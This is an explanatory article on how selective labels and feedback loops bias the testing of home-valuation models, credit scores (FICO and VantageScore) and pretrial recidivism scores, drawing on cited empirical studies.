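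Most lenders rely on specialist companies to test the models. One of the main ones is AVMetrics, whose chief executive described its methods to regulators in *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Kennedy, 2023). Every quarter, AVMetrics sends the models' developers between 750,000 and 1.2 million addresses of homes that have just sold. The developers have 48 hours to return their valuations, and AVMetrics checks that none of the models had access to the sale prices.

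A test has to hide the list price as well as the sale price, because the two are usually close and a model may already have the list price. The industry's usual target is for 90% of valuations to fall within 10% of the sale price. Wierks writes in *AVMs Take Center Stage as New Rules Spotlight Performance* that some models may "snap to" the list price, which helps them reach the target without valuing homes any better. Wierks works for First American, which sells AVMs, and the article is sponsored, but it cites an outside test. In 2024, the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, tested five models on the same 10,000 randomly chosen homes in 34 counties, using valuations from 2018 to 2023. One measure was how far a model's valuations jumped towards the list price or sale price when these became available. The models differed more on this than on anything else in the test, and some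 failed.

AVMetrics has developed a method for testing valuations made before the model could have seen the list price. Nobody knows in advance which homes will come up for sale, so the companies value every home in the country each month, producing more than 100 million valuations, which AVMetrics stores. If an owner lists a home in April and sells it in June, AVMetrics can compare the sale price with a valuation from March. In 2023, Kennedy reported that most of the companies considered the new approach fairer. One disadvantage is that the valuation is older when the home sells. If local prices rise by 2% between March and June, a valuation that was exactly right in March will appear about 2% too low.

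In this kind of blind test, the model doesn't see the list price, but the owner may still see the model's estimate. If the company published its March valuation and the owner used it to set the list price, the measured error would still be too small. This matters much less for a model that only lenders see, because its estimates can't have influenced the owner. The Zestimate can have, though, so even a blind test will favour models that share the Zestimate's mistakes.

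### What the American rule requires

A rule from six federal agencies has set quality standards for automated valuation models (AVMs) in American mortgage lending since October 2025. The underlying law, quoted in a HouseCanary paper on AVM standards, covers models that lenders use to make mortgages and that financial companies use to turn mortgages into securities. Zillow's public Zestimate is not part of a lending decision, so the rule doesn't govern how Zillow calculates its published error rates.

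Lenders must have policies and controls designed to ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates, protect against data manipulation, avoid conflicts of interest, require random sample testing and reviews, and comply with laws against discrimination. Wierks says lenders can do the testing themselves or pay a company such as AVMetrics to do it.

The rule does not set a maximum error, name a benchmark or require valuations from before a listing. A lender could therefore test a random sample of recent sales using valuations that included the list price, and report an error much lower than the one its refinancing customers face. The standard on manipulation might give a careful lender a reason to look further, because an owner could raise a home's valuation by listing it at a high price shortly before applying for a loan.

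Kennedy criticised the draft rule for being completely flexible and predicted that many lenders would do the minimum. The agencies had estimated that compliance would take each lender 13 to 18 hours a year, but Kennedy thought that proper testing for discrimination alone would take 100 to 400. AVMetrics sells such testing, so it would gain from stricter requirements. Still, the lack of a common standard makes models hard to compare. According to industry white papers summarised in AppraisersBlogs' *County Assessors' Standards*, most AVM companies calculate their own "confidence scores" and explain little about them. Kennedy proposed replacing these scores with the share of valuations that fall within 10% of the sale price, ideally using the same test homes for every model.

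Even with a common score, lenders could not test a model against recent sale prices for many of the homes they lend on. In a random sample of a lender's refinancing loans, most of the homes will have no recent sale price. The lender has to compare those valuations with appraisals, or test the model on other homes that did sell and assume that its errors are similar.

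## Credit scores that decide who borrows and at what price

Selective labels are a much bigger problem for loans than for house sales, because lenders turn away many applicants. A higher credit score means someone is more likely to repay, and lenders use the score to decide whom to approve and how much to charge.

### Applicants who never get a chance to repay

Suppose a lender scores 900 applicants, divides them into three equal bands and approves the top two. The table shows how many would default if everyone received the same loan.

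| Score band | Applicants | Would default | Lender's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 300 | 35 | Approve |
| Fair | 300 | 65 | Approve |
| Poor | 300 | 115 | Refuse |

The lender records 100 defaults among 600 borrowers, a rate of 16.7%. If it had approved all 900 applicants, 23.9% would have defaulted. The AUC (the same ranking measure as the AUROC that hospitals use) would be 0.66 for all applicants, counting ties as half, but it is only 0.59 for the borrowers. Because the lender has already turned away the people the score marked as most risky, its records understate both the default rate among applicants and how well the score ranks them.

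The only sure way to find out whether refused applicants would have repaid is to lend to some of them. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the usual way (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024, *Fighting Sampling Bias*). Monedo had historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants, which implies that roughly 73% to 84% of those it refused would have fallen that far behind.

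Kozodoi and colleagues also trained models on the usual borrowers and tested them on the random sample, where the standard model had an AUC of 0.80. Estimates of the AUC from the usual borrowers alone were typically wrong by 0.12. That error is several times larger than the AUC improvement of about 0.02 from the best method they tried.

*Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) suggests that the error from testing on accepted applicants differs between models, which makes it hard for a lender to pick the best one. The researchers ranked models by their AUC on accepted applicants and again by their AUC on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was just 0.0132, so choosing the model that did best on accepted applicants was hardly better than choosing at random.

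### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes of applicants they refused and use the estimates to build or test a model, a practice called reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes several versions. A lender can extrapolate from its borrowers to the applicants it refused, or it can give extra weight to borrowers who resemble those applicants.

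These methods usually assume that two applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to default, even if the lender approved one and refused the other. This is reasonable when a computer makes every decision from the recorded details. It fails when loan officers act on things they don't record. Suppose an officer interviews the 300 applicants in the Poor band and approves the 50 who seem most reliable, of whom 8 default. The lender might infer that 16% of the other 250, or 40 people, would also have defaulted, when the true number is 107. The lender can't discover this mistake from its own records, because they don't show how the refused applicants would have repaid.

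Extrapolation can go wrong even without such an officer. In the original example, the default rate rises from 11.7% in the Good band to 21.7% in the Fair band. If the lender assumes another rise of ten percentage points, it will expect 31.7% of the Poor band to default, but the true figure is 38.3%.

Kozodoi and colleagues used Monedo's random loans to check how well reject inference works in practice. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter cut the AUC from 0.80 to 0.67. Most of the established methods either changed the AUC by less than 0.01 or made it worse, while their own method raised it to 0.82. They conclude that reject inference has only modest potential to improve a model.

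They had more success estimating how well a model would perform. Their method takes each refused applicant's probability of default from an earlier model, draws a random outcome with that probability, and calculates the new model's AUC as if the outcomes were real. It repeats this many times and averages the results. The typical error in the AUC fell from 0.12 to 0.01. In simulations, the method still beat ignoring refused applicants even when the earlier model's probabilities were badly wrong. However, a lender with no random approvals cannot directly check whether the method works on its own applicants.

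Another option is to report a range. If the lender in the example assumes that Poor applicants default at least as often as Fair ones, but no more than three times as often, then between 18% and 33% of all applicants would default. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops such ranges for measures of a model's performance when unrecorded factors affect both approval and default. The range is only as reliable as the assumption, but anyone who doubts the factor of three can change it and see how much the range changes.

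*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes an outcome that exists but is hidden from one that exists only if the lender approves the applicant. Default fits the second description better. The same person might repay a small loan at 10% interest and default on a large one at 30%, so saying that a rejected applicant "would have defaulted" means little without specifying the loan.

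### Interest rates that cause defaults

Suppose two groups of borrowers would each have a default rate of 10% on the same loan. A score wrongly puts one group's risk at 14%, so the lender charges that group more, and the higher payments push its default rate to 12%. The score now appears to be wrong by two percentage points instead of four. The lender's records also show that this group defaults more often than the other, which seems to justify the higher price.

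The effect of a lower credit limit is harder to predict. The borrower has less to fall back on in an emergency, which could make a low score self-fulfilling, but also has less debt to repay, which could make it self-defeating.

Ordinary loan records can't show how much default the interest rate causes. People who pay high rates default more often, but that may be because the score correctly rated them as risky, or because high rates put off careful borrowers and leave the lender with riskier ones. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated these explanations with an experiment at a South African company that typically lent at about 200% a year. Most of its loans lasted four months, and the median loan was about $150, roughly a third of a typical borrower's monthly income.

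The lender posted offers to 57,533 former clients with good repayment histories and randomly varied three interest rates:

- The offer rate, printed in the letter, determined who was tempted to apply. It ranged from 3.25% a month up to the client's normal rate, which was usually 11.75%.
- The contract rate was what the borrower actually paid. In 41% of cases it was lower than the offer rate, and neither the borrower nor the loan officer knew this until after the loan had been approved.
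- The future rate applied to later loans. About half of the clients learned that they would keep their low rate for a year if they repaid on time, while the rest would go back to the normal rate.

Of the 5,028 people who applied, 4,348 received loans. Because the contract rate came as a surprise, Karlan and Zinman could compare borrowers who had accepted the same offer but then paid different rates. Any difference in default between them had to come from the rate, not from the kind of person it attracted.

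The contract rate had little effect on default. Borrowers were behind on their payments in 22% of months on average, and cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point lowered that share by about 0.6 percentage points. That result was only marginally significant, and the effects on the other measures of default were not distinguishable from zero. If the estimate is correct, the average discount of 3.5 points would reduce months in arrears by about a tenth.

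The future rate had a larger effect on default. Borrowers who could keep their discount by repaying on time defaulted 13% to 21% less than average, depending on the measure. They owed the same amount as borrowers without this incentive, so the difference came from what they stood to gain by repaying. The offer rate had no clear effect, so there was only weak evidence that high rates attract riskier borrowers.

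This is evidence against a large self-fulfilling effect from interest rates, but only for loans like these. On a typical $150 loan, a discount of 3.5 points saves the borrower about 1% of monthly income, so it is unlikely to prevent many defaults. A higher rate on a mortgage can take a much larger share of income. The borrowers had also repaid earlier loans, and first-time borrowers at the same company defaulted twice as often. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect. The data are consistent with the average discount having prevented almost a third of the cases in which an account went into collection, or none of them.

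### What happens when lenders lose information

A credit score can also determine whether people can borrow at all. American credit bureaus, the companies that keep records of people's debts, flag events such as bankruptcies and remove the flags after seven years. A person's score then rises overnight, although nothing else about the person has changed. In *Credit Market Consequences of Credit Flag Removals*, Dobbie, Keys and Mahoney (2017) followed 246,000 people who lost a flag between 2004 and 2013. After the removal, these people had more credit cards, higher limits and larger balances.

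A bad credit report might also cause default by making it harder to find work, since some employers check applicants' reports. Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*, using tax records of people who had gone through Chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which debtors repay part of what they owe under a court-approved plan. Removing the bankruptcy flag from their credit reports raised their scores and their borrowing but had no effect on their employment or earnings, so if the flag harms people, it doesn't seem to be by keeping them out of work.

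Bankruptcy flags contain real information about risk. In an earlier version of the paper, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) found that old bankruptcies that lenders couldn't see were strongly correlated with bad credit outcomes, even among people with the same basic characteristics. If the flags were purely self-fulfilling, people with these bankruptcies would do as well as similar people who had never been bankrupt. The flag may still have caused some of that risk, because years of expensive credit can leave lasting debts.

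Removing information about past defaults can also affect people who have none. Suppose 100 people with a past default have a 30% risk of defaulting again, and 400 people without one have a 5% risk. If lenders can no longer tell them apart, they will treat all 500 as having a 10% risk. This makes borrowing easier for the first 100 and harder for the other 400.

In *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2018) studied what happened in Chile when lenders lost access to records of past defaults. People whose predicted risk fell as a result borrowed 11.8% more, and people whose predicted risk rose borrowed 6.4% less. Total borrowing fell by 3.5%. Using a model of the market, they estimated an overall loss to borrowers and lenders under a variety of assumptions about how lenders set prices.

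Something similar happened in the United States in 2017, when credit bureaus deleted public records other than bankruptcies. According to *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets*, people who lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan. Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had such a record, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common. Comparing people who lost a record with people who never had one therefore misstates the effect of the deletion, because it changed borrowing in both groups.

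This evidence shows that credit records strongly influence borrowing, but not that low scores cause default. Low scores could even prevent some defaults. If some people default because a higher score let them take on too much card debt, their earlier low score had helped prevent default by limiting their borrowing, which made its prediction partly self-defeating.

### Comparing FICO and VantageScore on loans that FICO selected

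Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy most conventional American mortgages from lenders. For decades they relied on a credit score called Classic FICO and generally required at least 620. VantageScore, a company owned by the three main credit bureaus, offers a rival score called VantageScore 4.0. In July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced that lenders could use either score. FHFA's *Homebuying Advances Into New Era of Credit Score Competition* reported in April 2026 that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had begun accepting loans with the new score from approved lenders. In September 2026, according to The Mortgage Reports, they opened it to every lender they work with.

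The choice matters because the scores often disagree. A borrower with a FICO score of 720 might have a VantageScore anywhere from 660 to 800, according to *FICO isn't the problem. A premature two-score system is*, a National Mortgage News opinion article based on an analysis by the think tank AEI.

Anyone can compare Classic FICO with the newer scores using Fannie Mae's *Historical Credit Score Files*, which cover almost 30 million loans acquired between 2013 and 2025. The credit bureaus calculated the newer scores afterwards from archived data. But the files contain only loans that Fannie Mae bought, so nearly all the borrowers had passed the Classic FICO cutoff.

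FICO and VantageScore disagree about whose credit score this favours. FICO's *Analyzing the GSE Historical Data* argues that it disadvantages Classic FICO and can reduce the score's measured performance by as much as 15%. VantageScore (2025) argues that only Classic FICO benefits.

To see who is right, suppose the lender in the first example tests a rival score that is exactly as good as its current one. Each cell of this table shows how many of 100 applicants would default.

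| | Rival score: Good | Rival score: Fair | Rival score: Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current score: Good | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Current score: Fair | 10 | 20 | 35 |
| Current score: Poor (refused) | 20 | 35 | 60 |

The AUC of each score depends on which applicants the lender tests it on.

| Applicants in the test | AUC of the current score | AUC of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| All 900 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| The 600 approved | 0.59 | 0.66 |
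| The 300 with a current score of Fair | 0.50 | 0.66 |

FICO is right about rankings. The lender has removed everyone with a Poor current score, but the approved borrowers still include people with every rival score. The rival score therefore has a wider range among these borrowers and looks better at ranking them, though the two scores are equally good. The bias in house prices runs the other way, because a displayed estimate gains an advantage by moving the outcome towards itself.

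VantageScore has a point about the applicants missing from the records. The rival score rates 200 refused applicants as Good or Fair, and 145 of them would have repaid, which the records don't show. But the records also make the rival look safer than it is. Among approved borrowers it rates as Good or Fair, 11.3% default. If the lender switched to the rival and approved everyone in those two bands, 16.7% would default, the same as under the current score.

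The last row of the table resembles a test that VantageScore published in 2025. The company reported that its score identified up to 49% more defaults than Classic FICO at the start of the pandemic, but it had included only borrowers with FICO scores of 720 or less. It defended this cutoff as a stress test of the borrowers most likely to default. However, choosing borrowers by FICO score removes much of the variation that FICO could use to rank them. VantageScore could have chosen them by something else, such as the size of their deposit.

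VantageScore had also averaged the scores from the three bureaus for its own model, while using the middle or lower score for FICO. When AEI used the same method for both and included all the loans, Classic FICO did slightly better on two of three measures. On the third, the share of defaults that came from the tenth of borrowers rated riskiest, VantageScore 4.0 kept a small lead, with 32.9% to Classic FICO's 32.0%. Because even the full set of loans leaves out most people with scores below 620, AEI's test probably still understates how well Classic FICO ranks applicants.

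FICO's own newer score is FICO 10T. Milliman's *Analysis of FICO Score 10T and VantageScore 4.0 predictive power* (2026), which FICO paid for, tested both scores on the public loan files. FICO's *The GSE Data Is Public* reports that 10T did better on every measure and for every year of loans. Its lead was just over 6% on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, at any one score, between the share of defaulters and the share of other borrowers who fall below it.

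Neither of the newer scores was used to select these loans, so the comparison is fairer than one that includes Classic FICO, but it still isn't neutral. FICO says that 10T has much in common with Classic FICO, so the 620 cutoff probably removes more of 10T's range than of VantageScore's, which would make 10T's true lead larger than the measured one. Loan prices could have the opposite effect, because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac charge more for loans to people with low Classic FICO scores. If the extra cost causes some of these borrowers to default, any score that resembles Classic FICO will look more accurate. The South African experiment suggests that this effect may be small, but nobody has run a similar experiment with mortgages.

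Milliman had also compared the scores in May 2026 using credit bureau data, again with FICO's funding, and 10T came first then too. This test covered a wider range of borrowers because it included mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which has its own lending rules, but everyone in it had still obtained a mortgage.

The same gap undermines FICO's argument about people without a Classic FICO score. VantageScore says its model can score 33 million more Americans, nearly 5 million of whom could be ready for a mortgage. FICO replies that only 1,388 of nearly two million recent loans went to someone without a Classic FICO score. But lenders had little reason to approve such people while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac relied on Classic FICO, so that figure can't show how many of them wanted a mortgage or would have repaid one.

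### When lenders can choose the higher score

Internal documents released in 2026 show that the housing agencies had considered these problems. Weinstein, writing for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, reports that in 2022 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended approving FICO 10T and rejecting VantageScore 4.0. FHFA approved both. National Mortgage News reports in *Calls to rethink FHFA credit changes grow with FOIA reveals* that FHFA also concluded at the time that lenders should have to supply both scores for every loan, to prevent adverse selection. The current policy lets lenders choose one.

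Adverse selection here means that a lender will tend to submit whichever score makes the borrower look better. Suppose the lender in the example uses the rival score only when it gives a higher rating than the current one. Of all applicants the rival rates as Fair, 21.7% would default. But the lender will use that rating only for the 100 of them whom the current score rates as Poor, and 35% of those will default. The rival will appear to have badly underestimated the risk, although its accuracy has not changed.

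Under the new policy, some borrowers whom Classic FICO would have kept out will get mortgages, so researchers will be able to see whether they repay. But if lenders pick the more favourable score each time, the results will make VantageScore 4.0 look worse than it would if every lender used it for every applicant. Recording both scores for each loan would allow researchers to correct part of this bias. To learn about applicants whom both scores reject, someone would have to lend to a few of them at random, as Monedo did.

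## Recidivism scores that change detention and arrest

Courts can't easily copy Monedo and release defendants at random to see who reoffends. American judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, often with the help of a score that estimates the chance of a missed court date or a new arrest. COMPAS, a program originally designed to predict reoffending, is a well-known example. Researchers usually validate such scores against later arrests. Unlike a refused loan applicant, who has no repayment record, a jailed defendant has an arrest record, but the time in jail has affected it.

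### How one high score affects later arrests

Suppose a defendant's score implies a 50% chance of a new arrest within two years. The judge had planned to release the defendant but sees the score and orders jail until the trial. A defendant in jail can't commit offences in the community, so a new arrest before the trial becomes less likely. But someone who loses a job and a home while in jail may be more likely to offend afterwards. If the judge instead orders release with frequent check-ins and drug tests, officers are more likely to notice an offence that would otherwise have gone unrecorded.

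Suppose 100 defendants have this score, and the score is exactly right about what would happen if judges ignored it. Judges would release all 100, and police would rearrest 50 of them. Because of the score, judges instead jail 40 and put the other 60 under closer supervision. The table adds the effects one at a time, assuming for simplicity that nobody is rearrested both before and after the trial.

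| Effects included | Arrests of the 40 before trial | Arrests of the 40 after trial | Arrests of the other 60 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (judges ignore the score) | 8 | 12 | 30 | 50 |
| Jail prevents offences before trial | 0 | 12 | 30 | 42 |
| Jail also raises later offending by a third | 0 | 16 | 30 | 46 |
| Supervision also reveals more offences | 0 | 16 | 36 | 52 |

A validation study would find the score too high in the second and third rows and too low in the last. The last row is very close to 50, so a good match between scores and arrests doesn't show that the score had little influence. If supervision had revealed four extra offences instead of six, the match would have been perfect.

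### Measuring the effect of jail with judges' rotas

*The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) covers more than 420,000 cases in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. Of the defendants who spent at least three days in jail after their bail hearing, 46.2% were arrested again within two years, compared with 39.8% of those who got out sooner. Judges tend to jail people who were more likely to reoffend anyway, so this difference doesn't show that jail causes crime.

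The courts' rotas offer a better comparison. In Philadelphia, six bail judges rotate through morning, afternoon and night shifts, so a defendant's judge depends on who is on duty. In Miami-Dade, about 60 judges take turns at weekends. Some judges release many more people than others. Defendants' charges, criminal records and earnings did not predict whether they would face a lenient judge, as we would expect if the rota assigns judges at random.

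Researchers can then compare everyone who faced a lenient judge with everyone who faced a strict one, whatever the judge decided. Suppose lenient judges release ten more of every 100 defendants, and 1.9 more of every 100 are arrested again before their case ends. The two groups were alike to begin with, so the ten extra releases must have led to the 1.9 extra arrests, or 19 for every 100 extra releases. The actual estimate was 18.9. The table gives the results in terms of detention.

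| Period in which police make a new arrest | Effect of detention on the chance of arrest |
|---|---|
| Before the case ends | −18.9 percentage points |
| After the case ends | +12.1 percentage points |
| Any time within two years | −1.5 percentage points |

The two-year effect isn't the sum of the other two, probably because someone with arrests in both periods counts only once. It also has a margin of error of about 12 points, so detention could have prevented or caused a substantial number of arrests overall.

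The direction of a validation study's error can therefore depend on when it counts arrests. Jailed defendants will seem safer than their scores suggested if the study counts arrests only until the case ends, and more dangerous if it starts counting then. Some of this difference may arise because jailed defendants often plead guilty in return for a sentence they have already served, so their cases may end sooner and leave more of the two years for later arrests.

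These estimates apply only to defendants about whom judges disagree. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang calculate that about 13% of defendants would have received a different decision from the strictest judge than from the most lenient. These defendants more often faced misdemeanour and nonviolent charges. Another 36% would have gone to jail under any judge. That group probably includes many people with the highest risk scores, and jail may affect them differently.

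The method also assumes that bail judges affect later arrests only by releasing or jailing people, which is plausible because the courts assign trial judges separately. It further assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a stricter judge would. Megan Stevenson, who also studied Philadelphia, argued that judges there violate this second assumption often enough to matter. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found no systematic evidence of such violations.

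Jail may also raise a defendant's next risk score. In the same study, release lowered the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer defendants pleaded guilty. Risk scores usually take criminal history into account, so a defendant jailed because of a high score may leave with a conviction that makes the next score even higher, whether or not the risk of reoffending has changed.

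### New arrests and new crimes

Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest innocent people. Suppose 30% of released defendants in each of two districts commit another offence, but police catch a third of the offenders in one district and two thirds in the other. The rearrest rates are then 10% and 20%. A score that uses the defendant's address can match both rates exactly, so it will look better than a score that gives everyone the same risk, even though the rate of reoffending is the same in both districts. This kind of error in arrest data is called label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common view that a risk model should use all the data available.

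Predictions can make the problem worse by changing where police look for crime. Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed that PredPol, a popular program for predicting crime hotspots, directed police to predominantly Black neighbourhoods. According to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), the resulting arrests become new training data.

Suppose a city sends one patrol a day to either district A or district B, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes it has recorded in each. A patrol finds a crime on 11% of its days in A and 10% of its days in B. A's share of recorded crime will tend to grow, which brings A more patrols and therefore more recorded crime. In the long run, nearly every patrol goes to A and B accounts for hardly any of the recorded crime, although the two districts have almost the same crime rate.

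*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves, in a mathematical model, why such loops occur. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop but don't remove it. But Ensign and colleagues show that a city can stop the loop by changing the data it gives the program, which can then learn the true crime rates. In the example, dividing each district's recorded crimes by the number of days police spent there would give 11% and 10%, no matter how unevenly the city sent its patrols. To correct a rearrest rate in the same way, researchers would need to know how closely police and supervising officers had watched each defendant.

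Missed court dates mostly avoid this difficulty, because the court records them wherever police patrol. They are still missing for defendants in jail, though.

### Using lenient judges to test an algorithm

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced a method called contraction in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). It lets researchers compare an algorithm with judges without guessing what jailed defendants would have done. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied it in New York City, where they had records of 758,027 defendants from 2008 to 2013. Their algorithm predicted missed court dates, the only risk that New York law allowed bail judges to consider. The comparison has four steps:

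1. Take the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of their defendants.
2. Rank those released defendants by the algorithm's predicted risk. The court knows whether each of them came back.
3. Remove the riskiest, as if the algorithm had jailed them, until the release rate matches that of a stricter group of judges.
4. Compare the rate of missed court dates with the stricter judges' rate.

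The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. With the same number of extra detentions, the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. It could have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only an extra 2.8% of defendants. On average across the four stricter groups, the algorithm needed about half as many extra detentions as the judges.

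Contraction requires the groups of judges to have similar defendants, which the rota makes plausible. It also assumes that, among released defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges are on average as risky as those released by strict judges. If the lenient judges were unusually good at telling from a defendant's manner who would disappear, they would have jailed those people already, and their skill would make the algorithm look better than it is.

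To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model only on defendants whom the lenient judges had released, then used it to predict how often the stricter judges' released defendants would miss court. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predictions should have been too low, but they were close to the true rates. This doesn't rule out every kind of hidden difference, but it makes the most obvious objection less likely to be right.

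Contraction can't test an algorithm that releases people whom even the lenient judges jailed. To estimate what would happen if the algorithm made every decision, Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes with those of similar defendants whom judges had released. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail 41.8% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. These estimates rely on the same assumption as reject inference for loans, so they are weaker evidence than the contraction results. However, the gains were broadly similar under fairly extreme assumptions about information that judges could see but the data omitted.

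Missing outcomes also make it hard to check whether the algorithm's probabilities are right. It gave the riskiest 1% of defendants a 62.6% chance of missing court. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The algorithm may have overestimated the risk, or judges may have released those less likely to miss court.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic and analyses the problem by treating the choice of judge as an instrument, like the updates to the Zestimate. Even a simple version of this idea can limit the range of possible rates of missed court dates if every defendant were released. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 18 of them miss court. If the judge had released all 100, between 18 and 28 would have missed court, depending on how many of the ten jailed defendants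 would have done so. Other judges' defendants are similar, so the same range applies to them. If the most lenient judge had released only 60, of whom nine missed court, the range would be 9 to 49.

### Predicting what happens after a particular decision

A judge deciding whether to release someone needs to know the risk if that person goes free, but most risk models predict outcomes under the mix of decisions officials made in the past. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019) shows how misleading this can be with 100,000 simulated cases. In the simulation, 40% of people would have a bad outcome if no one were helped, and 4% if everyone were. Officials help 55% of people, mostly those at higher risk, so the overall rate is 17%.

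A model that correctly predicts people's risk if they receive no help will predict an average of 40%, which looks too high because it is more than twice the 17% in the records. A model that predicts an average of 17% matches the records, but officials who rely on it may withhold help from the people who need it most. Testing both models only on people who received no help doesn't solve the problem, because those people were at lower risk to begin with.

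Coston and colleagues use a method that corrects a model's predictions with the outcomes that officials did observe. For bail, let m be the predicted risk if the judge releases a defendant, and e the chance that the judge does so. Let R be 1 for a released defendant and 0 for a jailed one, and let Y be 1 if the defendant reoffends and 0 otherwise. The estimated outcome under release is

m + (R/e)(Y − m).

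For a jailed defendant, R is zero, so the estimate is the model's prediction. For a released defendant, the second term adds the prediction's error, with more weight if judges rarely release similar people. Suppose the model predicts a 40% risk for 100 similar defendants, and judges release 25 of them. The model predicts 10 reoffenders among those 25, but 12 reoffend. Because judges released only a quarter of the group, the second term multiplies the excess of two by four. This adds eight reoffenders to the 40 predicted for the whole group, for an estimated risk of 48%.

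Researchers can average these estimates over everyone with a similar score to check whether the score is calibrated for release. The method is called doubly robust because it gives the right average in large samples if either m or e is correct.

The data must include everything that affects both the decision and the outcome. This is doubtful for bail hearings, because judges can see a defendant's manner, which the records don't describe. Every defendant must also have had some chance of release, but courts often have to refuse bail in murder cases. Comparisons based on judges' rotas don't need a record of everything the judge saw, but they need judges who differ in leniency and handle similar cases.

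Coston and colleagues tested their approach on more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They wanted to predict whether someone would call again about the same child within six months if nobody investigated. A standard model looked better than one designed to predict risk without an investigation when they used the recorded outcomes, but worse when they used the doubly robust method.

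The researchers could not observe the true risk without an investigation, so they also checked the models against social workers' later decisions. If staff investigated the half of calls that each model rated riskiest, the standard model would miss nearly half of the cases in which social workers eventually removed a child from home, while the other model would catch 73% of them. Social workers can make mistakes, so this evidence is indirect, but missing so many serious cases is a strong reason to doubt the standard model.

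### How much scores change judges' decisions

All these effects are small if judges mostly ignore the score. Suppose the score leads them to jail an extra 5% of defendants. If each extra detention lowers the chance of a new arrest before the case ends by 18.9 percentage points, the overall arrest rate falls by only about 0.9 points.

Judges don't always follow formal advice. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang cite research showing that Philadelphia judges followed the city's bail guidelines only about half the time. That figure doesn't measure how much the guidelines influenced judges, because a judge who followed them might have made the same decision without them.

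A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, more directly measured the influence of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a set of risk scores. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a judge received the scores and a recommendation in randomly selected cases and decided the others without them.

Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, report that giving judges Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores had little impact on detention in a large randomised field trial. One reason may be that a judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature doesn't conclusively determine whether someone goes free, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) notes in a later analysis of the Dane County trial. Many defendants can't afford bail. In Philadelphia and Miami-Dade, judges had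 set monetary bail for 94.4% of the defendants who spent at least three days in jail.

Evidence that one score has little influence on detention doesn't make every validation study reliable. Other courts may rely more on their scores, and a score could affect supervision without affecting detention. Charges or criminal records may also lead a judge who ignores the score to jail many of the people it rates as high risk. The arrest records then show what would have happened without the score, but not what those people would have done if released.

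### What validation figures for COMPAS can support

Suppose a study finds that 60% of defendants with high COMPAS scores have a new arrest within two years, compared with 25% of those with low scores. This shows that COMPAS identified people who were more likely to have a recorded arrest under the court and police practices of the time. If those practices stay the same, a county could use the figures to predict the number of arrests. But a judge can't treat the 60% as the risk of releasing someone, or assume that jail would reduce that person's offending over the following two years.

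Comparisons between racial groups have a similar problem. A false positive is a high score for someone who has no new arrest, so jailing someone who would otherwise have reoffended can turn a correct prediction into a false positive. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that Black defendants were about four percentage points less likely to be released quickly than white defendants with similar cases. A study that counts arrests until the case ends could therefore exaggerate the false positive rate for Black defendants. Heavier policing could lower that rate by leading to more arrests among Black defendants with high scores. Coston and colleagues prove that equal error rates in the records imply equal error rates under a specified decision only if strong conditions hold.

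Court records contain little evidence of whether defendants who were jailed before trial would have come to court if released. In a recent study, Steging and Zbiegień used 90,732 Pennsylvania cases from 2016 to 2020 to train models that predict missed court dates. Only 0.01% of defendants who were refused bail missed court, usually because of something extreme such as an escape or a death. The researchers tried five ways of treating the defendants who had stayed in jail. One kept the recorded outcomes, as if these defendants would all have come to court, and another assumed that they would all have missed it. The other three left them out or used similar released defendants in their place, much as lenders do in reject inference.

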